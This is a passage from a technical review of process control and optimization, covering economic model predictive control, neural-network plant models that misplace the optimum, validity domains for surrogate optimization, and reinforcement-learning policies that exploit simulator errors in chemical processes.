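A variant that needs less computation checks the limits for only a few possible parameter values. *MPC strategies for density profile control with pellet fueling* (2025) tested this on a simulated fusion reactor that receives pellets of frozen fuel. The ordinary controller exceeded a density limit in four samples after firing a pellet because its model predicted a density below the limit. The version that checked several scenarios never exceeded the limit, and its tracking error was only slightly higher, at 0.569% instead of 0.549%. Both controllers tracked a setpoint, which suggests that even controllers of this kind need protection near a limit.

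Theory also bounds the economic loss. *Robust Economic Model Predictive Control without Terminal Conditions* (2019) proves a better performance guarantee for optimizing the worst cost within the tube than for optimizing the cost along its center. *Adaptive Economic Model Predictive Control* (2024) adds online parameter estimation to a tube, with a performance bound that worsens in proportion to the disturbance size, the initial parameter error and later parameter drift. *Adaptive Economic Model Predictive Control for linear systems with performance guarantees* (2024) uses soft constraints and takes no more computation than ordinary MPC, but it would need a tube to guarantee that the plant stays within its limits.

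Some results assume that the model error shrinks to zero at the target. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026), for example, assumes an error bounded in proportion to the state and input. The gain error in the example, 0.1u, is zero at u = 0 but 0.2 at the profitable point, u = 2.

### Carbon capture on a ship

*Machine learning-based hybrid dynamic modeling and economic predictive control of carbon capture* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares tracking and economic MPC for carbon capture on a simulated cargo ship. A solvent absorbs carbon dioxide from the engine exhaust and releases it when heated. Part of the heat comes from burning extra diesel, so capturing more carbon dioxide uses more fuel.

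The model combined physical equations that had inaccurate parameters with two neural networks trained on data from the simulated plant. The tracking controller followed a setpoint that minimized the same economic cost at steady state.

| Controller | Model | Average cost | Carbon dioxide captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Physical equations and networks | $0.285/s | 62.7% |
| Economic | Physical equations and networks | $0.262/s | 57.8% |
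| Economic | Inaccurate physical equations | $0.273/s | 53.0% |

With the better model, economic control cost 8% less, or about $2,000 a day. It burned less diesel and captured less carbon dioxide, since the assumed carbon tax was only $0.05 per kilogram, compared with $1.29 per kilogram for fuel. If the ship had to capture at least 60% of its carbon dioxide, the controller would need that limit as a constraint.

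The inaccurate model eliminated about half of the saving and reduced capture by nearly five more percentage points. Zhang and colleagues did not run the tracking controller with that model, so the study does not show which objective is more sensitive to mismatch. They compared average cost and capture, not how often the plant exceeded its temperature limits.

Computing time also limits how far ahead the controller can plan. It updates its inputs every 400 seconds. A five-step plan took 56 seconds to calculate, but a 15-step plan took 614 seconds, so the controller could not use the long horizons that some of the guarantees require.

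Stanford University's heating and cooling plant has used economic optimization since December 2015. The system computes a new 10-day plan every 15 minutes. Rawlings reports that it ran autonomously about 90% of the time and cut operating costs by 10% to 15% compared with the best team of human operators. He gives no comparison with tracking MPC.

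## Neural-network plant models that fit the data and misplace the optimum

A neural network can fit almost any smooth relationship if it has enough data, but it can still fail the adequacy conditions. Those conditions depend on slopes and curvature at the plant's optimum, while training usually optimizes only the match to measured values. Dake and colleagues tested how much this matters using the simplified vinyl acetate process, whose true optimum they knew.

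### Six ways to train a vinyl acetate model

They simulated the plant's response to 200 random settings and kept 30% of the results for validation. The feed rates and recycle fractions were within 30% of their best values, and the temperature was within 10%. The optimizer later searched the same ranges, so it never had to extrapolate.

The hybrid models used two small networks, one for each reaction rate, and the black-box model used one larger network. Five of the six cases used concentrations because plants usually measure those rather than reaction rates. The sixth used the rates, which only a simulation can supply, to check that the network and the data were good enough. In each case, the researchers trained 20 networks from different random starting weights and optimized each one from three starting points.

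| Model | Training data | Validation error | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Reaction rates | 0.7% | negligible |
| Hybrid | Concentrations, starting from the rate-trained weights | 1.5% | significant, only occasionally near zero |
| Hybrid | Concentrations | 2.2% | significant |
| Hybrid | Concentrations with 1% noise | 2.2% | just over 30% in the worst run |
| Black-box | Concentrations | 4.8% | larger than for the hybrids |
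| Black-box | Concentrations with 1% noise | 4.8% | over 50% in the worst run |

The validation error is the root-mean-square error divided by the mean concentration. Within each case, the 20 networks predicted nearly identical concentrations, so comparing the networks would not have alerted an engineer to a problem. Their predicted reaction rates were much less accurate, but a real plant would have no rate measurements to reveal this.

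The optimizer's starting points were random changes to the midpoint of the search range, which was also the plant's true optimum. The optimizer therefore started around the right answer, but with most of the networks it moved away. Dake and colleagues conclude that, with losses this large, a plant might earn more without real-time optimization.

The study simulates a plant with no constraint active at the optimum, so it shows a misplaced optimum and lost profit but not a violated constraint. It also optimized each model only once, so it does not show how far measurements from the running plant would have corrected the result.

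### Why a small prediction error is expensive

Revenue in the vinyl acetate process is about $3,940 a second and profit is about $293. A model that overestimates vinyl acetate output by 1% overestimates revenue by $39 a second, which raises predicted profit by 13% if costs are unchanged.

A short argument connects such errors to the loss. Let P(u) be the plant's profit and P̂(u) the model's, and suppose they never differ by more than e in the search range. If û is the model's optimum and uₚ⋆ the plant's, then

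P(û) ≥ P̂(û) − e ≥ P̂(uₚ⋆) − e ≥ P(uₚ⋆) − 2e.

The middle step holds because û has the highest predicted profit. The plant therefore loses at most 2e. For the plant to lose 30% of its profit, the model's profit must be off somewhere by at least 15% of that profit, which is only 1.1% of revenue. Validation errors of 2.2% and 4.8% are large enough to allow this. The comparison is rough, because the validation error averages seven concentrations over time. Still, the fits were close by the usual standard but not accurate enough for a process with such a thin profit margin.

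The bound assumes that the solver finds the highest point on the model's profit surface. Dake and colleagues used a solver that climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. When they plotted profit while varying only temperature and gas recycle, the surfaces for the plant and the rate-trained model each had one peak. The surfaces for the concentration-trained models had extra peaks, which Dake and colleagues call phantom optima.

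A small ripple in the predictions is enough to create such peaks. Without its safety limit, the plant with one decision variable earns 6u − 2u², with a single peak at u = 1.5. Suppose a model predicts

P̂(u) = 6u − 2u² + 0.05 sin(20u).

The model's error never exceeds 0.05, about 1% of the best profit of 4.5, but its predicted profit has two peaks, at u = 1.36 and u = 1.62, and a dip near the true optimum. The error changes quickly with u, so the model's slope is off by as much as 1. At u = 1.5 the model's profit curves upward but the plant's curves downward, so correcting the slope with plant measurements would not make this point a peak of the model. Dake and colleagues found a related problem in one of their hybrid models, whose optimum was close to a saddle point. They expect modifier adaptation to fail there.

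In the one-variable plant, the false peaks reduce profit by less than 1% because the margin is large. In a thin-margin process, the same relative error in revenue would reduce profit by a much larger percentage.

The slope error also limits how far the optimum can move. *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) notes that when a cost function is strongly convex (it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere), the gradient error bounds the error in the optimum. Dividing the slope error of 1 by the plant's curvature of 4 gives a maximum shift of 0.25, and both false peaks are within that distance of the true optimum.

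One response is to train the network on slopes as well as values. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) describes training on values alone and on both, with the slopes estimated from small changes in the inputs. Estimating slopes this way is easy with a simulator, but on a real plant it requires the slow, noisy perturbation experiments that make modifier adaptation hard to apply.

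### Training that moves away from a good model

The second case in the table tests whether a good model stays good with further training. The networks started from the rate-trained weights, which already located the plant's optimum, and continued training on noise-free concentrations.

Training had two stages. The first used Adam, a common stochastic method that estimated each step from a batch containing a fifth of the data. Adam does not check that a step reduces the error, which helps it escape poor solutions but also lets it leave good ones. The second stage used L-BFGS, which uses all the data and checks each step. In the first stage, the networks drifted away from their starting weights and the error rose. The second stage reversed only part of this increase, and most of the resulting models misplaced the optimum.

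With a smaller learning rate, Adam took shorter steps and the networks stayed close to where they started. Dake and colleagues do not consider this a remedy, since it only preserves an optimum that someone supplied. In practice, nobody would have the rate-trained weights.

The experiment rules out the explanation that the networks were too simple to represent the kinetics. The starting weights fitted the concentrations better than the final weights did, so the experiment doesn't show that concentration data are inherently insufficient to locate the optimum. A training method that reached such weights from a random start might also recover the optimum. The researchers suggest constraining the networks with chemical knowledge, for example by requiring a reaction rate to rise with temperature, or limiting how sharply the networks can curve, but they tested neither idea.

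A control experiment suggests that the form of the equations matters more than the amount of data. Optimizing with the conventional rate law, fitted to about 0.25% of the data, lost only 1.28% of profit when the data were noisy.

### Keeping the search near the data

In other cases the optimizer moves outside the range of the training data. *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021) describes an engine model whose best design had negative emissions. The optimizer had chosen a combination of fuel mass and engine speed that had no training data. Engineers can prevent this by constraining the optimizer to the model's validity domain.

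The simplest domain bounds each variable by its minimum and maximum in the data. This works if the data fill the resulting box, as they may when engineers choose the simulation points. Operating records often don't fill it, because operators and controllers move variables together. If a plant has run hot only at high feed, the box still permits high temperature at low feed, where the model has no data.

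**The convex hull.** This is the smallest convex region that contains all the data points. A candidate u is inside it if it is a weighted average of the data points uᵢ:

u = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ, with Σᵢ λᵢ = 1 and every λᵢ ≥ 0.

The optimizer chooses the weights λᵢ along with u, and ordinary solvers can handle these conditions because they are linear. In the engine example, the constraint produced designs that resembled the training data. The hull still includes any holes in the data and gaps between clusters. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) therefore divides the data into clusters and lets the optimizer choose a point in any one cluster's hull.

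**One-class classification.** A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the data from valid examples alone. The optimizer then has to satisfy

Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖u − uᵢ‖²) ≥ ρ,

where the sum runs over the data points that define the boundary, and training determines their weights αᵢ and the threshold ρ. The number γ determines how quickly each point's influence fades with distance. The sum is large near several data points and close to zero far from all of them.

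Suppose the one-variable plant has run at feeds of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. With equal weights and γ = 10, the sum is 0.43 at the edge of each cluster and 0.10 at u = 1.5. A threshold of 0.42 permits feeds up to about 1.1 and from about 1.9, while the convex hull permits everything between 0.9 and 2.1. The classifier therefore excludes the true optimum, which is in the gap, and the best permitted feeds earn about 4.2 instead of 4.5.

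Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, use the shape of the data to choose between the hull and the classifier. They apply persistent homology, which draws a circle around each point and slowly enlarges the circles. Clusters that stay separate, or holes that stay open, over a wide range of circle sizes are probably real features. If the data have any such features, the method uses the classifier. Otherwise, it uses the hull.

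They tried both domains on eight two-dimensional data sets. For each data set, they trained a network on a known function and minimized the network's prediction. The table gives the gap between the predicted and true values at the chosen point.

| Shape of the data | Error with convex hull | Error with classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
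| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The classifier performed about as well as the hull or better in every case, but the topological test would not always have selected it. A banana shape has neither holes nor separate clusters, so the test cannot distinguish it from a convex shape, and the method would have chosen the hull in the case where the hull did worst. On the box, which also looks suitable for a hull, noisy outliers stretched the hull into areas with little data.

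Schweidtmann and colleagues also applied the method to records from a sulfur recovery unit in Priolo, Italy. The networks had 20 inputs, and the topological test found holes and a separate cluster in the data. The optimizer took a third of a second to find an air flow that the networks predicted would give almost exactly the required gas composition. The researchers could not check whether the plant would have responded as predicted, because they had no physical model of the unit.

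Some methods limit how far the optimizer can move from the nearest data point, or penalize its distance from the average of the data. Ensemble methods train several models and reject points where their predictions differ widely. They assume that the predictions will differ where the models are wrong.

*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2024) adds the predicted outcome as a dimension of the convex hull. The weights λᵢ that produce u must also give the predicted profit when applied to the measured profits. The optimizer therefore cannot choose a point where the predicted profit is far above anything the plant has earned nearby.

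Zhu and Burer compared this with three other domains in 37,800 experiments on seven test functions. The next table covers the runs with evenly spread data. Errors are relative to those with simple bounds, and each entry is the median across the seven functions.

| Validity domain | Error in the predicted value | Distance from the true optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | 1 | 1 |
| Convex hull | 0.87 | 0.95 |
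| Isolation forest (rejects outliers) | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Extended hull | 0.41 | 0.86 |

The extended hull more than halved the forecast error but moved the chosen point only about 14% closer to the true optimum. A more accurate forecast helps an engineer decide whether to apply a result, but it helps much less in finding a better operating point.

### Would a validity domain have saved the vinyl acetate models?

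Bounds would not have helped, because the search range already matched the range of the data. The convex hull and the classifier would have excluded some corners of that range, but both depend only on where the data lie, and all three noise-free hybrid cases used the same settings. Each method would have produced the same domain for the rate-trained model, which found the optimum, as for the other two, which mostly did not. Poor coverage therefore cannot explain the difference between the models' results.

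This benchmark would also make such methods look better than they are. The true optimum is at the center of the data, so any rule that keeps the optimizer away from the edges pushes it toward the right answer. A fair test would shift the data range so that the optimum was off-center.

The extended hull might have removed the false peaks where the model predicted more profit than the data supported, but it can also exclude a true peak. If the one-variable plant has run only at u = 1 and u = 2, its profit was 4 both times, so every weighted average of the observed profits is 4. A perfect model predicts 4.5 at u = 1.5, so the constraint excludes the best operating point. More data near the peak would reduce this problem.

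Rejecting points where the 20 networks disagree about concentrations would have excluded few of them. A rule based on disagreement about profit might have been more useful, because the thin margin magnifies small differences. Averaging the networks' profit surfaces could also help if their errors are independent. In the ripple example, averaging 20 models with ripples in random positions would typically shrink the ripple by a factor of about 4.5 and put the predicted optimum within 0.06 of the true one. Averaging would not remove errors that all the networks share, and Dake and colleagues did not report how much of the error was shared.

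The remaining options use new measurements from the plant. A trust-region method would have moved the plant back from a false peak once measured profit fell below the prediction. This protects against a misleading model surface even if the optimizer searches only within the data.

Hart, McQuarrie and colleagues (2025) use a related idea in *Toward real-time optimization through model reduction and model discrepancy sensitivities* to correct the solution from a fast, simplified model. They run the detailed model once at that solution, fit a simple function to the difference between the two models, and calculate how far the difference should move the optimum. One run improved the results considerably in two simulated problems, controlling an airborne contaminant and locating the start of a wildfire. But a single run cannot determine the slopes of the difference in many directions, so the method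 relies on prior assumptions for the rest. In the vinyl acetate process, which has five decision variables, the result would depend heavily on those assumptions.

### Retraining after a change in the feed

New data are essential when the plant changes. The gas-separation surrogate of Rebello and colleagues, trained on 6,029 simulated operating points, worked well before the feed changed. In five successive optimizations with different objectives, its purity and recovery predictions were within 1.7 percentage points of the plant's values. The optimizer kept a margin of 2 points above each lower limit, and the plant met every limit once it had settled. At the active limits the plant did slightly better than predicted, so the optimizer's curse did not appear here.

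The carbon dioxide share of the feed then rose, and methane purity fell from 92.3% to 76.9% because the sorbent bed could not hold the extra carbon dioxide. The network had no input for feed composition, so rerunning the optimization would have returned the same operating point.

The system decides when to retrain from the accumulated shortfall

I(n) = Σᵢ max(0, (r − yᵢ)/r),

where yᵢ is the purity in cycle i and r is the purity after the last optimization. Retraining starts when I reaches 0.20, for example after 20 cycles at 1% below the reference. The rule ignores the first 15 cycles after a change and, in this test, required the shortfall to last for five cycles. It therefore triggered after 21 cycles, 20 of which were below the 90% purity limit.

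The researchers then ran the simulated plant at 45 random settings within 40% of the current ones, and 43 of the runs settled. Retraining the network on these samples reduced its average purity error on the validation samples from 9.3 to 0.9 points. The new optimum shortened the feed step from 191 to 132 seconds, so less carbon dioxide entered in each cycle. The network predicted a purity of 92.2%, and the plant delivered 90.3%.

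This time the prediction was too optimistic by about twice the average validation error. This is consistent with the optimizer's curse, since a network given only a few new samples has more errors for the optimizer to exploit, but a single case cannot prove it. The 2-point margin was just enough to absorb the error, and without it the plant would probably have missed its purity limit.

Collecting the samples would take much longer on a real unit. In the simulation, every run started from the same saved state, but a single physical unit would have to do the runs one after another. At about 17 cycles per run and 13 minutes per cycle, 45 runs would take about a week, and some would produce gas below the specification. The reported results do not account for this time or the off-specification gas.

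Targeted samples also helped in *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, where the largest stress errors on the test designs were in a corner of the design space with one training design.

### Where to sample when the sorbent is wearing out

In their last test, Rebello and colleagues let the sorbent lose half its capacity over 160 cycles. The network had no input for this loss either. The accumulated shortfall triggered retraining after 47 cycles, when the sorbent had 85% of its original capacity and the purity was 91.8%, still within specification. Without retraining, the purity would have fallen below 90% about 65 cycles later.

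The new operating point had to work for the rest of the decay, so the researchers compared two sets of samples, one covering the remaining capacities from 85% down to 50% and the other using only the final capacity.

| Samples used for retraining | Predicted purity | Purity at the end | Cycles below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 83.3% | 50 |
| Capacities from 85% to 50% | 95.4% | 88.6% | the last 44 |
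| Final capacity only | 93.3% | 92.6% | 1, just after the move |

The training data covered the whole range of capacities, but the network had no way to distinguish samples by capacity. Two runs with the same settings and different capacities therefore looked like contradictory measurements, and the network predicted a value in between. The plant was better than predicted at first, at 98.3%, and much worse at the end. A margin of 4.27 points, more than twice the usual one, did not prevent the violation.

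Validation again failed to reveal the problem. The average purity errors were similar, at 0.57 points for the first set and 0.51 for the second, because each network was validated on samples from the same mixture of capacities as its training samples. Engineers would need to validate the first network at the final capacity to see that it was wrong there.

Sampling at the final capacity requires knowing in advance how far the sorbent will decay. It also requires a simulator, since a bed with 85% of its capacity cannot produce data for a bed with 50%. In this study the simulator also served as the plant, so the samples were exact. A simulator of a real unit would have errors, and retraining would copy them into the network.

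## Reinforcement-learning policies that exploit simulator errors

A reinforcement-learning policy can learn to rely on errors in its simulator, because training rewards any behavior that scores well there. Inspecting the network's weights does not reveal which of its control actions depend on an error.

### How training keeps optimistic errors

Training repeats a short loop. The policy controls a set of simulated runs, the simulator scores each one, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the actions in high-scoring runs become more likely. In the simplest version, which Petsagkourakis and colleagues describe in their 2020 study of chance constraints, the update is

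θ ← θ + (ℓ/S) Σₛ (Jₛ − J̄) ∇ log p(s),

where θ stands for the weights, ℓ is the step size, S is the number of runs, Jₛ is the score of run s and J̄ is the average score. The last factor is the change in weights that makes the actions of run s more likely. A run that scores above average pulls the weights toward its actions, and one below average pushes them away.

No term in this formula depends on the plant. Suppose the heat release in the one-variable plant is u², where u is the feed, and must not exceed 1, but the simulator predicts 0.8u. Two simulated runs at feeds of 1.0 and 1.2 both stay within the simulated limit and earn 4.00 and 4.32. The second is above average, so training makes higher feeds more likely, although a feed of 1.2 would put the real heat 44% over the limit. Training keeps raising the feed until it reaches 1.25, where the simulated heat meets the limit.

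If the simulator instead modeled the heat as 1.2u, training would settle at a feed of 0.83, and the plant would earn only about 10% less than it could.

The search is also very large. Petsagkourakis and colleagues allowed up to 200 updates with 1000 simulated batches each, or 200,000 batches in total. At 240 hours a batch, a single real reactor would need about 5,500 years to run them. Few simulators have been checked against plant data over the full range of conditions that so many batches can reach.

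Some algorithms add learned models, which can also be wrong. Pan and colleagues trained one neural network to predict the remaining score and one network per limit to predict the worst future violation. At each step, a search picks the action with the best predicted score among those whose predicted violation, plus a back-off, is zero or less. The search can exploit errors in any of these networks even if the simulator is perfect. Their back-offs therefore had to cover network error as well as random process parameters.

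### Simulation optimization bias

Engineers often train on many versions of a simulator with randomly drawn parameters ξ. The aim is a policy with a high average score J(θ) over all possible versions, but training sees only n of them and maximizes

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ J(θ, ξᵢ).

Robotics researchers use the name simulation optimization bias for the amount by which the best score on the sampled simulators exceeds, on average, the best score attainable over all of them:

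E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0.

This is the optimizer's curse with policies as the options.

Suppose the policy is a single number, the feed rate u, and the one-variable plant has no safety limit. The profit is au − 2u², where a varies across possible plants with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Training on n sampled plants sets u to a quarter of the average value of a in the sample.

| Sampled plants | Average profit predicted in training | Average profit over all plants |
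|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 4.63 | 4.38 |
| 20 | 4.53 | 4.48 |

The best fixed feed earns 4.50 on average. With n samples, the predicted profit is 0.5/n above this and the delivered profit is 0.5/n below it, so more samples reduce both errors. Drawing new simulators at every update also helps, because training then cannot adapt to one fixed set.

Sampling more simulated plants does not help if the real plant differs from all of them. A policy can have almost no simulation optimization bias and still rely on an equation that is wrong in every version of the simulator.

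### Where false rewards come from

The most familiar source of simulator error is wrong physics. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) simulates a polymerization reactor that releases heat and can run away at about 365 K, 15 K above one of its setpoints. The simulator assumes perfect mixing and ignores that the liquid thickens as polymer builds up. Thicker liquid usually transfers less heat to the cooling jacket, so a policy trained in this simulator could push conversion further than a real reactor's cooling allows.

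Sparse data cause a different kind of error in simulators fitted to measurements. The equations may be flexible enough, but little constrains them between data points. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* used a simulator made of Gaussian processes fitted to 32 batches with six control steps each. That gives 192 examples for a function of five inputs (three concentrations, light and nitrate feed), which would cover fewer than three values per input on a regular grid.

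Numerical errors in a simulator can create product from nothing. Suppose a tank holds 1 mole of reactant, which reacts at an hourly rate of three times the amount present, and a crude simulator advances in half-hour steps. It calculates that 1.5 moles react, adds 1.5 moles of product, and resets the negative amount of reactant to zero. A policy could exploit this by adding reactant just before each step. Durkin and colleagues used a solver designed for fast reactions, which avoids this error.

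A simulator can also miss a violation between two checks. Pan and colleagues check their reactor's 420 K limit only every 24 minutes, so the policy would receive no penalty for a brief temperature peak between checks.

### Penalties with the wrong weight

A policy trained on a perfect simulator can still be bad if the score gives the wrong weight to a limit. Most policy algorithms cannot enforce limits directly, so engineers subtract a penalty from the score for each violation. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, warn that a large penalty weight tends to make the policy over-cautious and a small one tends to make it ignore the limits.

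Both effects appear in the one-variable plant. Suppose the feed fluctuates around its target with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the score includes a penalty of κ times any excess over the limit of 1.

| Penalty weight κ | Best target feed | Time over the limit | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 99% | 4.36 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 12% | 3.72 |
| 1000 | 0.73 | 0.3% | 3.28 |

With a penalty weight of κ = 1, the penalty is smaller than the limit's multiplier of 2, so exceeding the limit is profitable. With κ = 1000, the plant earns 18% less than it would at the limit. Engineers cannot tell from the weight alone how often the plant will exceed the limit, so several of these studies tune back-offs to a stated probability of exceeding it.

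The discount factor also affects how strongly a policy avoids a runaway. In Durkin and colleagues' reactor, the policy earns up to 10 points for each half-hour near the setpoints and loses 1000 in a runaway. They trained with a discount factor of 0.9, which multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step of delay. Staying at the setpoints indefinitely is then worth at most 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 points. A runaway 22 steps (11 hours) ahead counts for 0.9²² × 1000, or about 98 points, so an action that causes one loses about as much as the plant could gain by staying on target. A runaway within the next few steps would still outweigh that gain.

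### Training on a fitted model of the process

The early process studies date from 2020 and 2021. In one test, Petsagkourakis and colleagues trained a policy for the pigment culture on the known equations with random parameters. In the other, they treated the equations as unknown and fitted a Gaussian process to eight simulated batches.

| Training model | Target | Batches within all limits, no back-off | With back-off | Product, no back-off | With back-off |
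|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Gaussian process, 8 batches | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171 | 0.153 |

Without back-offs, the policy trained on the Gaussian process made slightly more product than the other policy and broke limits more often. Adding back-offs reduced its product by 11%, compared with 2% for the other policy. This would fit a policy exploiting errors in a sparsely fitted model, but the two tests also used different disturbances and penalties. The paper does not state whether the test batches for the Gaussian-process policy ran on the Gaussian process or on the original equations. If they ran on the Gaussian process, the 97% measures only how the policy handles the model's estimate of its uncertainty.

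*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* provides a clearer test because it trained the policy on a model fitted to data, then ran the policy on the equations that had generated the data. The process is a six-day culture of microalgae that makes lutein, a yellow pigment. The policy sets the light and the nitrate feed once a day, subject to limits on biomass, nitrate and the ratio of lutein to biomass.

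The study uses the model's uncertainty twice. Back-offs keep the culture away from its limits, and the score at each step is

reward − Σⱼ ζⱼσⱼ² − κ × (violation of the tightened limits),

where σⱼ² is the variance of the model's prediction for concentration j. The weight ζⱼ is 300 divided by the variance of that concentration in the data. A prediction whose variance is 1% of the data's variance therefore costs 3 points per step, which is a lot in a process where a whole batch scores about 15. The penalty keeps training away from conditions where the model has seen little.

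How the simulator draws its random errors also matters, because independent errors at each step would partly cancel over a batch. The simulator instead updated the Gaussian process with each simulated result during a batch, so each simulated batch followed one consistent version of the process. A model error of the same size and sign at all six steps would add up to six times the single-step error, whereas independent errors would add up to only about 2.4 times.

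| Controller | Runs within all limits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, on the fitted model | 100% | 15.29 |
| Policy, on the original equations | 100% | 15.23 |
| Optimization with average parameters (four versions) | 4.8% to 6.8% | 16.61 to 16.68 |
| Nonlinear MPC with average parameters | 14.8% | 11.58 |

The policy scored 0.06 lower on the original equations than on the model used to train it. The researchers suggest that sampling or a small model error could explain the gap. Scores varied by about 0.1 between batches, so the sampling error over 500 runs is below 0.01, and model error is the more likely explanation. The model overestimated the policy's score by only 0.4%.

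The 500 clean runs are too few to prove that the study reached its target of meeting all limits in 99.9% of batches. They show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 99.4%. Showing 99.9% at the same confidence would take about 3,000 clean runs.

The optimizations with average parameters scored about 9% more than the policy and broke a limit in more than nine out of ten runs. The optimizer ran the culture up to its limits and ignored random variation between batches. Its model had the right equations, so the violations did not come from exploiting structural error. The MPC controller often failed to find any solution within the limits, which explains its low score. The paper notes that neither benchmark represents stochastic MPC, which also accounts for uncertainty.

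The main results do not include a policy trained without the uncertainty penalty, so they show that the whole method worked on this culture but not how much the penalty contributed, or how far a policy would have exploited the fitted model without it. The researchers expect the policy to do worse if a batch starts outside the range of initial conditions used in training. The policy's weights stayed fixed during operation, whereas an MPC controller can refit its model.

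### Why pessimism helps

The uncertainty penalty is a form of pessimism because it rates unfamiliar conditions as worse than the model predicts. The Gaussian-process scheme for RTO measured each chosen point on the plant, but offline training takes no new measurements that could correct an overly optimistic model.

Let V(π) be the plant's score under policy π and V̂(π) the model's. Suppose an allowance U(π) is at least as large as the model's error for every policy. If π̂ maximizes V̂ − U and π⋆ is the best policy for the plant, then

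V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − U(π̂) ≥ V̂(π⋆) − U(π⋆) ≥ V(π⋆) − 2U(π⋆).

With a pessimistic surrogate, the chosen policy falls short of the plant's best policy by at most twice the allowance at that best policy. This replaces the bound for a surrogate without pessimism, which was twice the largest error anywhere in the search range. Large errors in conditions that the best policy never reaches no longer affect the bound, so data from good operation are the most useful.

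The argument fails if U is too small. A Gaussian process calculates its variance from an assumed smoothness, so if the real process changes more abruptly, the variance can be small even where the prediction is wrong.

### Learning from plant records

Durkin and colleagues argue for training policies without a simulator. Detailed dynamic simulators are expensive to build and slow to run, and many processes have none. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains a policy on records of past operation, without further trials.

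This removes the simulator but not the exploitation. Many algorithms learn an action value Q(s, a), the total reward expected after taking action a in state s. They fit it to the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over all possible next actions a′. The records contain only a few of those actions. For the rest, Q is an extrapolation, and the maximum picks whichever action it overrates most.

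The errors also accumulate, because each target contains an earlier estimate. If every maximization overstates the next value by δ, the total overstatement B settles where B = γ(B + δ), so B = γδ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, B is nine times δ. Offline training cannot reveal the error by trying the overrated action.

Durkin and colleagues list several pessimistic remedies. Some methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions, and conservative Q-learning deliberately learns low values. Implicit Q-learning, which they used as a baseline, never evaluates an action outside the records. It estimates the value V of a state by weighting squared errors unevenly. They set the weighting parameter to 0.9, so recorded actions that did better than V count nine times as much as those that did worse.

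Suppose the records contain three actions in the same state, with values of 2, 4 and 6, which average 4. The uneven weighting gives V = 5.45, which is close to the highest recorded value, and the estimate can never exceed that value. The method then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher values. This prevents the policy from choosing actions that aren't in the records, but if the 6 was partly luck, the estimate is still too high.

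### Randomizing the simulator

Domain randomization, or training on randomly drawn parameters, is the usual way to keep a policy trained in a simulator from exploiting the simulator's errors. It works because an action that succeeds only at one exact parameter value gets little reward on average. The random kinetic parameters in the pigment culture protected the policy in this way.

A wide enough range can sometimes cover a structural error too. In the heat example, the simulated heat is hu, with h averaging 0.8, while the plant releases u². Suppose h varies randomly and training finds the highest feed that stays within the simulated limit in 95% of cases.

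| Standard deviation of h | Feed chosen | Real heat (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 0.05 | 1.13 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

A standard deviation of 0.2 keeps the plant safe and costs about 6% of its profit. The policy is safe only because the range for h happens to be wide enough. Repeated measurements at a single feed would lead to a narrow range, just as more data shrank the margin in this example, and the resulting policy would be unsafe.

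### Correcting actions during operation

Two studies from 2025 do part of the optimization while the plant is running. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Durkin and colleagues generated training data by simulating a reactor under conventional controllers whose tuning varied randomly over a factor of ten. They simulated 100 runs of 100 hours each for starting the reactor, for switching from one polymer grade to another, and for switching back. Baseline policies trained on this data left steady offsets from the setpoints.

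Their remedy is a second network that predicts a cost, the sum of the deviations from the concentration and temperature setpoints. At each step, the controller takes the policy's proposed action a and moves it downhill in predicted cost:

a ← a − η∇ĉ(s, a),

where η is a step size. The network's structure makes the cost convex in the action, so it has no false valleys that could trap the correction. Convexity reduces accuracy, however. In one of the two grade changes, the average prediction error was 2.20, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network. The convex network tended to overpredict high costs, which at least is the pessimistic direction.

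The correction reportedly improved the policies, which stayed stable in all three tasks and could outperform conventional control. The convex shape does not guarantee that the minimum is in the right place, and a convex approximation can be wrong outside the records without showing any uncertainty. The cost also measures distance from the setpoints, so the correction protects a temperature limit only if staying near the setpoint keeps the temperature within that limit.

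Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, drop the policy network and search for the best action at each step. The controller chooses the action that maximizes

Q(s, a) − λ₁φ(s, a) − λ₂‖a − a₋₁‖²,

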